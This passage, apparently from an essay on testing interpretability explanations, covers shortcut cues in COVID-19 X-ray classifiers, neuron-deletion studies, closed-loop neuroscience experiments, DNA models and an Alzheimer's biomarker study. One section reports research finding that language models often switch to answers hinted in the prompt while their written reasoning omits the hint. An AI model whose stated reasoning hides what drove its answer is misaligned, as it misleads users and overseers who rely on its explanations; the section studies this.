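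Saliency maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, as they should, but they also frequently highlighted the letters that mark the left or right side of the patient's body. The style of these letters was different in each source. The researchers predicted that swapping the letters between a positive and a negative X-ray would raise the negative one's COVID-19 score and lower the positive one's. The maps also highlighted the shoulders, which tended to be higher in the positive X-rays, so the researchers moved the shoulders of a negative X-ray up to its top corners. As a control for each edit, they made the same kind of change with 1,000 random patches of equal size.

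The effects were measured in log-odds, the logarithm of the odds. The odds are the probability of COVID-19 divided by the probability of its absence.

| Edit | Change in log-odds | Effect on the odds | Random patches with a larger effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive X-ray's marker on the negative one | +13.85 | Multiplied by about 1 million | 4 of 1,000 |
| Negative X-ray's marker on the positive one | −5.63 | Divided by about 280 | 0 of 1,000 |
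| Shoulders moved up in a negative X-ray | +6.57 | Multiplied by about 710 | 4 of 1,000 |

The last column follows from the researchers' formula for the p-value, (*r* + 1) / (*n* + 1), where *n* is the number of random patches and *r* is how many had a larger effect. A p-value of 0.005 with 1,000 patches means *r* was 4.

The random patches make it very unlikely that pasting alone caused the changes. But most of them presumably contained soft grey tissue instead of bright letters, so a letter in a style that neither source used would have been a better control. The p-values come from comparing different patches in the same X-rays, so they don't show how often the marker would determine the model's answer for other patients.

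DeGrave and his co-authors trained further networks to make negative X-rays look positive and positive ones look negative, hoping to find clues the saliency maps might have missed. These networks changed the opacity of the lungs, which is a real sign of the disease, but they also added or removed markers and altered the borders of the image. The classifiers reliably gave the altered X-rays the opposite diagnosis. Because several features changed at once, the researchers still needed separate edits, like the marker swap, to tell which features the classifiers relied on.

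The researchers conclude that only a minority of the networks' performance came from genuine signs of COVID-19. This estimate is rough because the edits do not measure how much each clue contributed. The networks lost half of their performance on X-rays from Spain, and evidence suggests that some of the remaining half also came from irrelevant clues. For example, infected and uninfected patients were positioned differently in the Spanish X-rays too. Good results at a new hospital therefore cannot replace tests that change the suspected clue.

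### Deleting selective units

In the cases above, an explanation suggested a prediction that turned out to be right. Predictions based on how selective a unit is have been less successful. If a unit responds to only one class, it seems natural to expect the network to depend on it. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, tested this by deleting units and measuring how much worse the network became. They defined selectivity as

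selectivity = (*m* − *r*) / (*m* + *r*),

where *m* is the unit's average activation for the class that excites it most and *r* its average activation for all other classes. A unit that averages 3 for cats and 1 for everything else has a selectivity of (3 − 1) / (3 + 1) = 0.5. A unit that responds only to cats has a selectivity of 1.

In a network trained on handwritten digits, a unit's selectivity had almost no correlation (0.095) with the harm that deleting it caused. In a network trained on CIFAR-10, the correlation was −0.428, so deleting the more selective units tended to do less harm. Nearly all of this correlation came from the early layers, and the later layers showed no relationship. In a network trained on ImageNet, deleting highly selective units did no more harm than deleting unselective ones.

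Morcos and his colleagues measured the effect on the network's overall performance, which can hide a large effect on one class. *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (2023) describes experiments in which deleting selective units made a network worse at some classes and better at others, so its overall accuracy stayed the same. Even without such gains, a network that lost the ability to recognise one of 1,000 equally common classes would lose only 0.1 percentage points of accuracy. A test of a unit that responds to cats should therefore measure how well the network recognises cats without it.

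Even allowing for this objection, there is evidence against the idea that selective units are especially important to the whole network. Instead of deleting units after training, Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, added a term to the training loss that either discouraged or encouraged selectivity. Discouraging it raised the accuracy of one network by more than 2%, and encouraging it lowered accuracy in every network and on every dataset they tried. Selective units may still matter while a network is learning. *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* reports that they appear in the first rounds of training, and that deleting them does more damage then than later.

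*Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) suggests, based on such results, that researchers have focused on single neurons because these are easy to understand, and that they should study properties spread across many neurons instead. The deletion experiments support the narrower conclusion that a unit's selectivity for a class is a poor guide to its importance. Morcos and his colleagues did not measure selectivity for features such as curves, and they leave open whether the result would be the same. Their experiments are therefore not evidence against studying neurons like the curve detector in InceptionV1.

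### Hints that models leave out of their explanations

A language model can explain its own answer when users ask it to write out its reasoning first. Researchers have tested such explanations by asking a multiple-choice question twice, once without a hint in the prompt and once with one. If the model switches to the option the hint points to, they check whether its written reasoning mentions the hint.

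*Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Turpin, Michael and colleagues, 2023) tested GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 with prompts that hinted at an answer. Either the right answer to every example question in the prompt was option A, or the user suggested an answer. On 13 reasoning tasks, hints towards wrong answers lowered accuracy by as much as 36 percentage points. The researchers read 426 explanations that supported the hinted answer, and only one mentioned the hint.

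Yanda Chen, Joe Benton and colleagues at Anthropic ran similar tests on models trained to reason at length, in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39% of the time. These explanations were more informative than the earlier ones, but a reader would usually not have learned from them what decided the answer.

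These experiments test reliance the way the edited X-rays do, with the hint in place of the marker. They need a similar control because a model can give different answers to the same question by chance. If 5% of answers switch to a particular option when nothing has changed, and 30% switch to it when a hint is present, about a sixth of the switches would have happened anyway. In those cases, omitting the hint doesn't make an explanation unfaithful.

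The rates also depend on the hint. A model can copy a suggested letter without any written working, so it can use the hint and write about something else. This is harder when the model can solve a problem only by writing down the intermediate steps. The percentages therefore don't measure how often written reasoning is unfaithful in general, and newer models have replaced all four of those tested. However, the results show that an explanation can be fluent and lead logically to the answer without being faithful. A mention of the hint doesn't establish reliance either, because a model could mention a hint that had no effect on its answer.

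### Unnatural edits, backup units and rival circuits

Editing the input or the network can produce something that never occurs in ordinary use. For example, an X-ray with shoulders pasted into its top corners does not show a real patient, and the model's score for it may depend partly on the visible joins. Pasting in random patches is a useful control because they leave joins too. But a control can only remove effects that it shares with the edit, so this one would not correct for any response to the impossible anatomy.

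Amplifying a unit raises a similar problem. Anthropic held the Golden Gate Bridge feature at a high value and showed that the feature could affect Claude 3 Sonnet's output. An experimenter would have to lower the feature's activation on an ordinary question about San Francisco, and see whether the answer changes, to learn whether the model relies on the feature when it answers that question.

Deleting a unit means replacing its activation with a chosen value, and no value is neutral for every unit. Morcos and his colleagues found that holding units at their average activation did more harm than holding them at zero. This may be because many of those units are usually inactive, so they seldom take their average value. Yavuz found the opposite in the experiment on capital cities, where setting the neurons to zero did far more harm than setting them to their average for other capitals. The 12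 neurons had nearly the same activation for every question, with a typical size of 2.53 and a typical deviation of 0.12. Setting them to zero therefore removed a signal that was much the same for Paris as for any other capital.

One control may not be enough. Setting 12 random neurons to zero had almost no effect, which made the chosen neurons look special. The problem appeared only when Yavuz gave the chosen neurons the values they had taken on other questions.

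A deletion can also have too little effect because other parts of the network compensate for it. Yavuz cites two examples from language models. Wang and colleagues studied attention heads, which move information from one token to another, and found "backup" heads that take over when an experimenter removes the heads that normally perform a task. McGrath and colleagues described the "Hydra effect", in which later layers compensate for a deleted one. Such a network may use the backup only after the deletion, whereas in the network that uses the larger of A and B, both units are active from the start. A small drop in performance therefore doesn't prove that the deleted part was unimportant in the intact network.

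Even a large effect may not identify a unique cause. A circuit is a set of units and connections that together carry out some computation, and several circuits can pass the same test. Suppose a model prefers "Scar" to "Simba" by 3.5 points, and this lead falls by 1 point for each of 12 neurons that is changed. Changing any four of them reverses the preference. There are 495 ways to choose four neurons out of 12, so an experimenter could find one of these groups and report it as the circuit for the answer, even though the other 494 would pass the same test.

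In this example, the 12 neurons also divide into three groups of four, each of which can reverse the preference alone. If the model's lead were 6.5 points, reversing the preference would take seven neurons, and any two groups of seven out of 12 must share at least two. Non-overlapping groups that can each reverse the preference should therefore be more common when the lead is smaller.

Yavuz's measurements on real models fit this pattern. For each question, Yavuz tried all 4,096 subsets of 12 neurons and found that their effects mostly built up gradually as more neurons changed. Separate groups of neurons could each reverse the model's preference in 13 of the 15 questions where its lead was below 4 points, but in only 4 of the 13 where its lead was 4 points or more. This evidence is preliminary because Yavuz chose the 4-point cutoff after seeing the results for one of the three models.

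For the *Lion King* riddle, the smallest group that reversed the preference had four neurons in one model, seven in another and eight in the third. Copying in activations from an unrelated riddle also considerably weakened the preference for the right answer, so some of the effect across the riddles came from disrupting that answer. To claim that particular neurons carry the answer "Simba", an experimenter would have to show that their activations push the model towards "Simba" more than activations from other riddles do, and then look for other groups that do the same.

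## Using explanations to learn about brains, biology and medicine

Some researchers explain a network to learn about what its data describe, such as a brain cell, a stretch of DNA or a disease. They first infer from the explanation that the network relies on some property, and then infer from that reliance that the property matters to the cell, the DNA or the disease. The second inference can be wrong even when the first is right. For example, the COVID-19 networks did rely on the marker letters in X-rays, but those letters have nothing to do with the virus.

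Researchers can test whether an explanation is true of the model by changing the input and observing the output. Testing whether it is also true of the world requires a real-world experiment, or at least new real-world data. In neuroscience, researchers can run such an experiment within days, on the same cell that the model describes.

### Showing the image to the animal

Researchers cannot compute the gradient of a brain cell, so they fit a network to the cell's responses and use feature visualisation on the network instead:

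1. They show an animal thousands of photographs and record how strongly its cells respond to each one.
2. They train a network to predict these responses from the photographs.
3. They synthesise the image for which the network predicts the highest response from a chosen cell.
4. They show this image to the same animal and record from the same cell.
5. They compare the response with the prediction and with the cell's responses to other images.

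The last two steps can expose errors that the recorded data cannot. Suppose a brain cell follows the formula of the invented unit, max(0, 2*p* + 0.2*f* − 1), and the animal has seen only snails and furry cats. A network that computes max(0, 2.2*f* − 1) predicts every recorded response exactly, with 1.2 for the cats and 0 for the snails, although it ignores the pointed outline. If no value can exceed 1, an image of fur without the pointed outline produces the network's maximum response of 1.2, but the cell would not respond to it at all.

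Walker and Sinz and their colleagues named this procedure the "inception loop" in *Inception loops discover what excites neurons most using deep predictive models* (2019). They recorded from more than 2,000 cells in the primary visual cortex of each of five awake mice. Each mouse saw 5,100 photographs for half a second each, including 100 that the researchers repeated ten times to measure how consistent the cells were. Overnight they trained the network, which also took account of the mouse's eye position, pupil size and running, and synthesised an image for each of 150 cells. Over the following days they found the same cells again under the microscope and tested the images:

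| Synthesised image compared with | Cells | Stronger response to the synthesised image | Significantly stronger | Significantly weaker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image from a linear version of the network | 750 | 569 | 228 | 10 |
| Best striped patch | 150 | 131 | 93 | 2 |
| Best photograph, masked to match in size and contrast | 150 | 114 | 52 | 11 |
| The same photograph, unmasked | 150 | 102 | 62 | 11 |

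Most cells responded more strongly to the synthesised images, many of which contained corners, checkerboards or curved strokes, than to the best striped patch, whereas in the standard account that goes back to Hubel and Wiesel, cells in this area respond best to edges and stripes of a particular orientation. The gain over photographs was smaller, since only about a third of the cells responded significantly more to the synthesised image than to the best masked photograph. The best photographs also looked very similar to the synthesised images, so the corners and curves are unlikely to be artefacts of the optimisation. The researchers chose cells that responded reliably and whose responses the network predicted fairly well, so the result may not extend to other cells.

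### Driving cells in monkeys

*Neural Population Control via Deep Image Synthesis* (Bashivan, Kar and DiCarlo, *Science*, 2019) applied a similar method to V4, an area further along the visual pathway of monkeys. The researchers matched recorded cells to units in a network that had learned to recognise objects, then synthesised images to excite chosen cells. According to MIT News' *Putting vision models to the test*, the cells were on average about 40% more active for these images than for natural ones. For most of the cells they tested, the researchers could also raise the target cell's activity with little increase in the cells around it.

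The model predicted responses to natural images with nearly 90% accuracy, but its accuracy for the synthesised images was only about 54%. An image can therefore excite a cell strongly even when the model is wrong about how strongly. DiCarlo told MIT News that the models are useful whether or not anyone understands how they work. That is fair if the aim is to control a cell. The drop in accuracy matters more if the aim is to learn what the cell responds to, because the model is less reliable for the synthesised images, which are supposed to show this.

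In *Evolving Images for Visual Neurons Using a Deep Generative Network*, Ponce, Xiao and colleagues (2019) avoided this problem by testing pictures directly on the cell instead of fitting a model to it. They used a generative network that turns a list of 4,096 numbers into a picture. An experiment began with 40 random textures, and a monkey looked at each while the researchers recorded how often the cell fired. The program kept the ten lists whose pictures made the cell fire most, and made 30 new lists by combining and randomly altering the better ones. It repeated this for up to 250 generations, over one to three hours.

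They ran 46 such experiments in six monkeys, on sites in the inferior temporal cortex, a late stage of the visual pathway. In 25 of them, the strongest response to an evolved image differed significantly from the strongest response to a natural one, and the evolved image produced the stronger response in 24 of those. The researchers describe in detail one site where a natural image produced the stronger response. It responded slightly more to photographs of a staff member who visited the monkeys every day in a protective mask and gown than to the evolved images.

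Images evolved for one cell on different days were similar, each showing a brown object topped by a smaller pink or brown region with dark spots. Of 2,550 natural images, the cell responded most to those of monkeys' faces and torsos. The evolved image excited the cell more than the photographs did but did not look like a real monkey, so the obvious label, "monkey", may not fully describe what the cell responds to. Images evolved for other cells contained shapes that match no familiar category.

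Ponce and colleagues also tested whether the evolved images help predict how cells respond to ordinary photographs, which was the main doubt about synthesised images for artificial networks. They used AlexNet's activations to find photographs that were similar to a cell's evolved image, moderately similar or very different, and showed them to the monkey. The cells responded most to the similar ones. This successful prediction about natural images is better evidence than a high response to the evolved image alone.

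The generative network could still have contributed some of the details. As a check, the researchers used striped patterns to separately measure the preferred orientation of each site in the primary visual cortex. The orientations in the evolved images correlated at 0.59 with those measurements, compared with 0.01 when the researchers shuffled the pairs. *Neuronal tuning aligns dynamically with object and texture manifolds*, a later paper, has one site guide two searches at once, each in a different generative network, and mixes their images at random. Details that appear in both results are less likely to come from either network.

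### Many images for one cell

A single best image does not show which of its details the cell needs. In *Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields*, Ding, Tran and colleagues (2026) therefore synthesised 20 images for each cell that were as different from one another as possible but were each predicted to produce at least 85% of the response to the best image. They then showed the images to mice and tested 500 cells, which they had picked because their images varied a lot. On average, the cells responded at 75% of the level for the best image, which was somewhat below the prediction but still strong.

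The mice might not have been able to see the differences, since their vision is blurry. To rule this out, Ding and colleagues trained a simple classifier to use the activity of many cells together to tell pairs of images apart. It was right about 80% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, so the visual cortex did register the differences that the individual cell did not respond to.

In many cells the variation had an unexpected form. The cell responded to almost any sample of a particular texture in one part of the area it monitors, but only to one fixed pattern in the other part. A researcher who had only the best image would see one sample of the texture and could easily mistake its exact arrangement for part of what the cell detects.

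Photographs alone would be a poor way to find this out. In the same study, Ding and colleagues ran more than 41 million pieces of photographs through their model, and only 0.006% reached 85% of the predicted response to the best image. At that rate, a set of 5,000 would contain 0.3 such pieces on average. So for many cells, the 5,000 photographs that Walker and Sinz searched may have included none that came close to the best image, and their comparison cannot establish that no natural image would do as well.

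Other recent work also studies the images that excite a cell least. *Dual-feature selectivity enables bidirectional coding in visual cortical neurons* used networks fitted to cells in two visual areas of macaques to synthesise the most and least exciting images for each cell, and searched more than a million natural images for both extremes. It focused on cells that respond to most images to some degree, because a cell that is usually silent cannot respond much less. For the more active cells, the least exciting images can reveal selectivity that the most exciting image does not show, as they did for channels in image networks.

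Researchers have extended the method to people, usually measuring whole brain regions instead of single cells. *Human brain responses are modulated when exposed to optimized natural images* combines an image generator with a model of how human visual areas respond. The program first generates 100 images from each of 1,000 classes to find the most promising classes, then refines the images within those. *Understanding Human Amygdala Function with Artificial Neural Networks* synthesises images for models of the amygdala, a region involved in emotion. Researchers can use such a model to predict which images will excite the amygdala, but to test the prediction they have to measure people's brain responses to those images.

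### From a cell's response to its function

The review *Convolutional neural networks for vision neuroscience* presents closed-loop experiments as a step from correlation towards causal evidence. This is right for the link between the image and the cell, because the experimenters choose the image. If the cell fires more whenever they show it, the image is the cause.

The experiments do not establish what the cell's firing contributes to the animal's sight or behaviour. Ding and colleagues suggest that their two-part cells help to separate objects from their background, because the two parts prefer different degrees of fine detail, and detail often differs across an object's border. This hypothesis is reasonable, but a cell could respond to borders without the mouse using that response to find objects. Testing the hypothesis would require silencing or directly exciting the cells while the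 mouse performs a task that depends on borders.

The review also proposes using synthesised images to control one brain region and observe the effect on another. But an image that excites V4 also affects other regions by other routes, so if one of those regions becomes more active, the V4 cells may not be the cause. Using very different images that excite the same V4 cell equally could reduce this problem. If the second region responded equally to all of them, the shared response in V4 would be a more likely cause than any detail of the images.

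### Reading patterns out of a DNA model

A DNA molecule is a long sequence of four chemical letters, A, C, G and T. Proteins called transcription factors attach to it and help switch genes on or off. Each tends to attach at a short pattern of letters, called a motif. Biologists can measure where a protein sits on a cell's DNA, but they cannot tell from the measurement alone why the protein attached there rather than at one of the many similar sequences elsewhere.

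In 2021 Žiga Avsec and colleagues introduced BPNet, a convolutional network that predicts these measurements at each letter of the DNA from the sequence alone. They applied it to four proteins in mouse stem cells. *Widespread low-affinity motifs enhance chromatin accessibility and regulatory potential in mESCs* later trained a version on five proteins, using about 155,000 stretches of DNA and keeping three whole chromosomes for the final test. A network that predicts well on chromosomes left out of its training must have learned something that recurs across the genome.

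Attribution then recovers the motifs. DeepLIFT scores each letter by comparing the network's activations for the real sequence with those for a reference sequence, so its scores depend on this baseline, as they do for integrated gradients. Another program groups similar short, high-scoring stretches into candidate motifs. Attribution is easier to interpret here than in photographs, because a highlighted run of letters is itself a pattern that researchers can insert or alter.

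Researchers test how motifs work together by inserting them into neutral sequences and running the model. Suppose the model predicts a binding signal of 10 for the neutral sequence, 14 with motif A inserted and 12 with motif B inserted. If the effects were additive, inserting both would give 16. If the prediction is 30 when the motifs are ten letters apart and 16 when they are 200 apart, the model has learned that A and B reinforce each other at short distances.

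Avsec and his co-authors found rules of this kind. For the protein Nanog, the model predicted stronger binding when the spacing between motifs matched the turns of the DNA helix, which completes a turn about every 10.5 letters, so that the motifs faced the same side of the molecule. They also found that one protein's motif could help a second protein bind more than the second protein's motif helped the first. They tested the cooperation by using CRISPR to edit single letters in the genome of living cells, and the measured binding supported the model's predictions. An edit that breaks a motif tests whether nearby binding depends on it, but a direct test of the spacing rule would also require inserting or deleting letters to change the distance between motifs.

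Unlike experiments inside the model, these edits support conclusions about the world. *Multiomics and deep learning dissect regulatory syntax in human development* tested 138 pairs of motifs in models for 189 types of cell, using 100 neutral sequences and five versions of each model. It also removed motifs by replacing their letters with those the attribution method scored as most neutral. Repeating the test with five versions guards against quirks of any one training run. But all five learned from the same measurements, so they could all reproduce a pattern that exists only in those measurements.

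Biologists can also check the motifs against experiments done outside living cells, where fewer other molecules can influence where a protein attaches. *JASPAR 2026*, a database of binding patterns, used BPNet models and attribution to obtain motifs for 240 human proteins, then checked them this way. Because the two methods are so different, a fault in either one would not easily explain agreement between them.

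Even a correct motif can belong to a different protein from the one named in the label. *Interpreting regulatory mechanisms of Hippo signaling through a deep learning sequence model* used BPNet to study several proteins in mouse cells, including TEAD4 and YAP1. These two proteins were found at closely matching places on the DNA, which fits earlier evidence that YAP1 attaches to DNA through TEAD4. A model could therefore correctly use TEAD4's motif to predict YAP1's position, even though YAP1 itself does not recognise that sequence.

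### A faithful explanation of a quirk

*ChromBPNet*, which describes another DNA model, shows that a model can learn the biases of a measurement method along with the biology. To find which parts of the genome are open to proteins, scientists can add DNase I, an enzyme that cuts DNA where it is accessible, and count the cuts at each position. But the enzyme also cuts some sequences more readily than others. Suppose a position gets five cuts because the DNA is open and three more because of the sequence there. A network trained on the counts has to predict eight, and a faithful explanation will credit both causes.

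*ChromBPNet* illustrates this with a stretch of chromosome 20. Attribution on the uncorrected predictions highlighted the letters the enzyme prefers. The researchers had trained a separate network to predict the enzyme's preference from background DNA, and they used it to remove this part of the signal. After the correction, the false highlights disappeared and the motifs of two proteins, CTCF and ZBTB7A, stood out. Two alternative corrections, one with a much simpler model of the enzyme, left false highlights.

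A better attribution method would not have solved this problem, because the original scores were accurate. The uncorrected predictions did depend on the letters the enzyme prefers, and a more faithful method would only have marked those letters more clearly. The researchers could recognise the quirk because biologists already knew the enzyme's preference. Otherwise, they could have mistaken the same highlights for a new motif.

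The philosopher Emily Sullivan gives a general account of such cases in *Understanding from Machine Learning Models* (2020). She argues that "link uncertainty", a lack of scientific evidence connecting a neural network to the phenomenon, limits what scientists can learn from the network more than the difficulty of seeing how it works, which many people assume is the main obstacle. On her view, scientists can learn from a model whose details they do not know if other research supports the connection. Without that support, they may learn nothing about the world even from a fully transparent model.

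In *Scientific Exploration and Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Carlos Zednik and Hannes Boelsen describe explanation methods as tools for exploration that can be useful before such evidence exists. The methods can help scientists decide more precisely what they want to explain, point to relationships that may be causal, and suggest possible explanations to investigate.

The two positions are compatible, and the DNA models support both. As Sullivan would expect, knowing what the uncorrected model relied on did not make it a good guide to open DNA. But attribution made it possible to see which part of the link between the model and the world was weak. Opacity is still a problem, because without an explanation a scientist may not know which part of that link needs testing.

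### Fragments of DNA in the blood

A 2026 study of Alzheimer's disease shows how much testing remains after an explanation suggests something new. Dying cells release short fragments of DNA into the blood. The company Prima Mente trained Pleiades, a model with seven billion adjustable weights, on human DNA and its methylation, a chemical marking that affects how cells use their genes. A classifier then combined the model's representations of many fragments to predict whether a person had Alzheimer's. The training data came from 81 people in an Oxford study, about half of whom had been diagnosed with the disease. Those with and without a diagnosis were similar in age and sex.

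Earlier research had linked Alzheimer's to DNA methylation, and the trade publication GEN describes Pleiades as a model that analyses changes in methylation. Goodfire's *Using Interpretability to Identify a Novel Class of Alzheimer's Biomarkers* reports that the Alzheimer's classifier built on Pleiades depends mostly on the length of DNA fragments instead. The researchers first trained probes that could read both methylation and fragment length from the model's activations. They then trained a sparse autoencoder on the same activations and used gradients to estimate which of its features most affected the diagnosis. Nine features accounted for most of the classifier's performance, and all nine were strongly correlated with fragment length.

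This is good but incomplete evidence that the model responds to fragment length. A feature can correlate with length but respond to something else that varies with it. A more direct test would be to shorten the fragments in the input and see whether the diagnosis changes. This would need a control, because cutting letters from a fragment also removes some of its sequence and methylation.

Goodfire instead tested, without using Pleiades, whether fragment length carries information about the disease. The researchers calculated seven measures of length for each of 354 regions of the genome, which gave 2,478 candidates. They drew 100 random samples from the training group and kept the 11 candidates that were useful in at least 90 of them. A simple statistical model used these 11 to classify 25 people from a different group of patients and controls. The researchers built comparison models in the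 same way from methylation and from estimates of which cell types had released the fragments.

The results use the AUC, which here is the chance that a randomly chosen patient gets a higher score than a randomly chosen person without the disease. Random guessing would give an AUC of 0.5.

| Information used | AUC on 25 new people | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Fragment length | 0.78 | 0.56–0.95 |
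| Methylation | 0.55 | 0.29–0.79 |
| Types of cell | 0.54 | 0.31–0.78 |
| All three | 0.84 | 0.66–0.97 |

Fragment length did best of the three used alone, but with only 25 people, its true AUC could be barely above guessing. The intervals overlap so much that its lead over methylation could be due to chance. The repeated sampling protects less against this than it may seem to, because all 100 samples came from the same 81 people and share whatever was unusual about them.

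Goodfire also tested the final classifier on people with Parkinson's disease, and it did no better than guessing (0.51). The researchers take this to suggest that the signal could help distinguish Alzheimer's from Parkinson's. The result could equally mean that the classifier does not transfer well to data from another study. Testing it on Alzheimer's patients from the same source as the Parkinson's patients would show which explanation is right.

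The inference from the model to the world is the weakest part, as Goodfire acknowledges. Fragment length may reflect the disease or how the data was collected. If patients' blood stood longer before processing than other people's, and this changed the fragments, the model would learn to detect the delay. To reduce such effects, the researchers replaced each measurement with its rank among the regions of the same person's genome. The ranks would stay the same if a delay made every fragment ten letters longer, but if it affected some regions more than others, they would change and the false signal could survive.

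The second group of patients also provides some protection, because a quirk found only in the Oxford samples would not have helped there, although one common to both groups would have. In its account of the work with Prima Mente, Goodfire lists confounders and doubt about which signals would hold for new patients among the project's main difficulties.

No independent group appears to have confirmed the finding. Goodfire says validation on larger groups is under way. GEN reports that Pleiades detected early Alzheimer's and Parkinson's with a success rate of 89%, or 97% when combined with protein markers, but these figures are for the whole model and cannot confirm that fragment length is a sign of disease. To confirm that convincingly, researchers would need to fix the 11 measures in advance and apply them to many new patients at other hospitals, with staff who process every sample identically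 and do not know the diagnoses.

Such a study could justify a blood test, since a doctor can use a reliable sign without knowing its cause. Researchers looking for a treatment would still have to find out why the fragments differ, and whether the process that changes them contributes to the disease or results from it.
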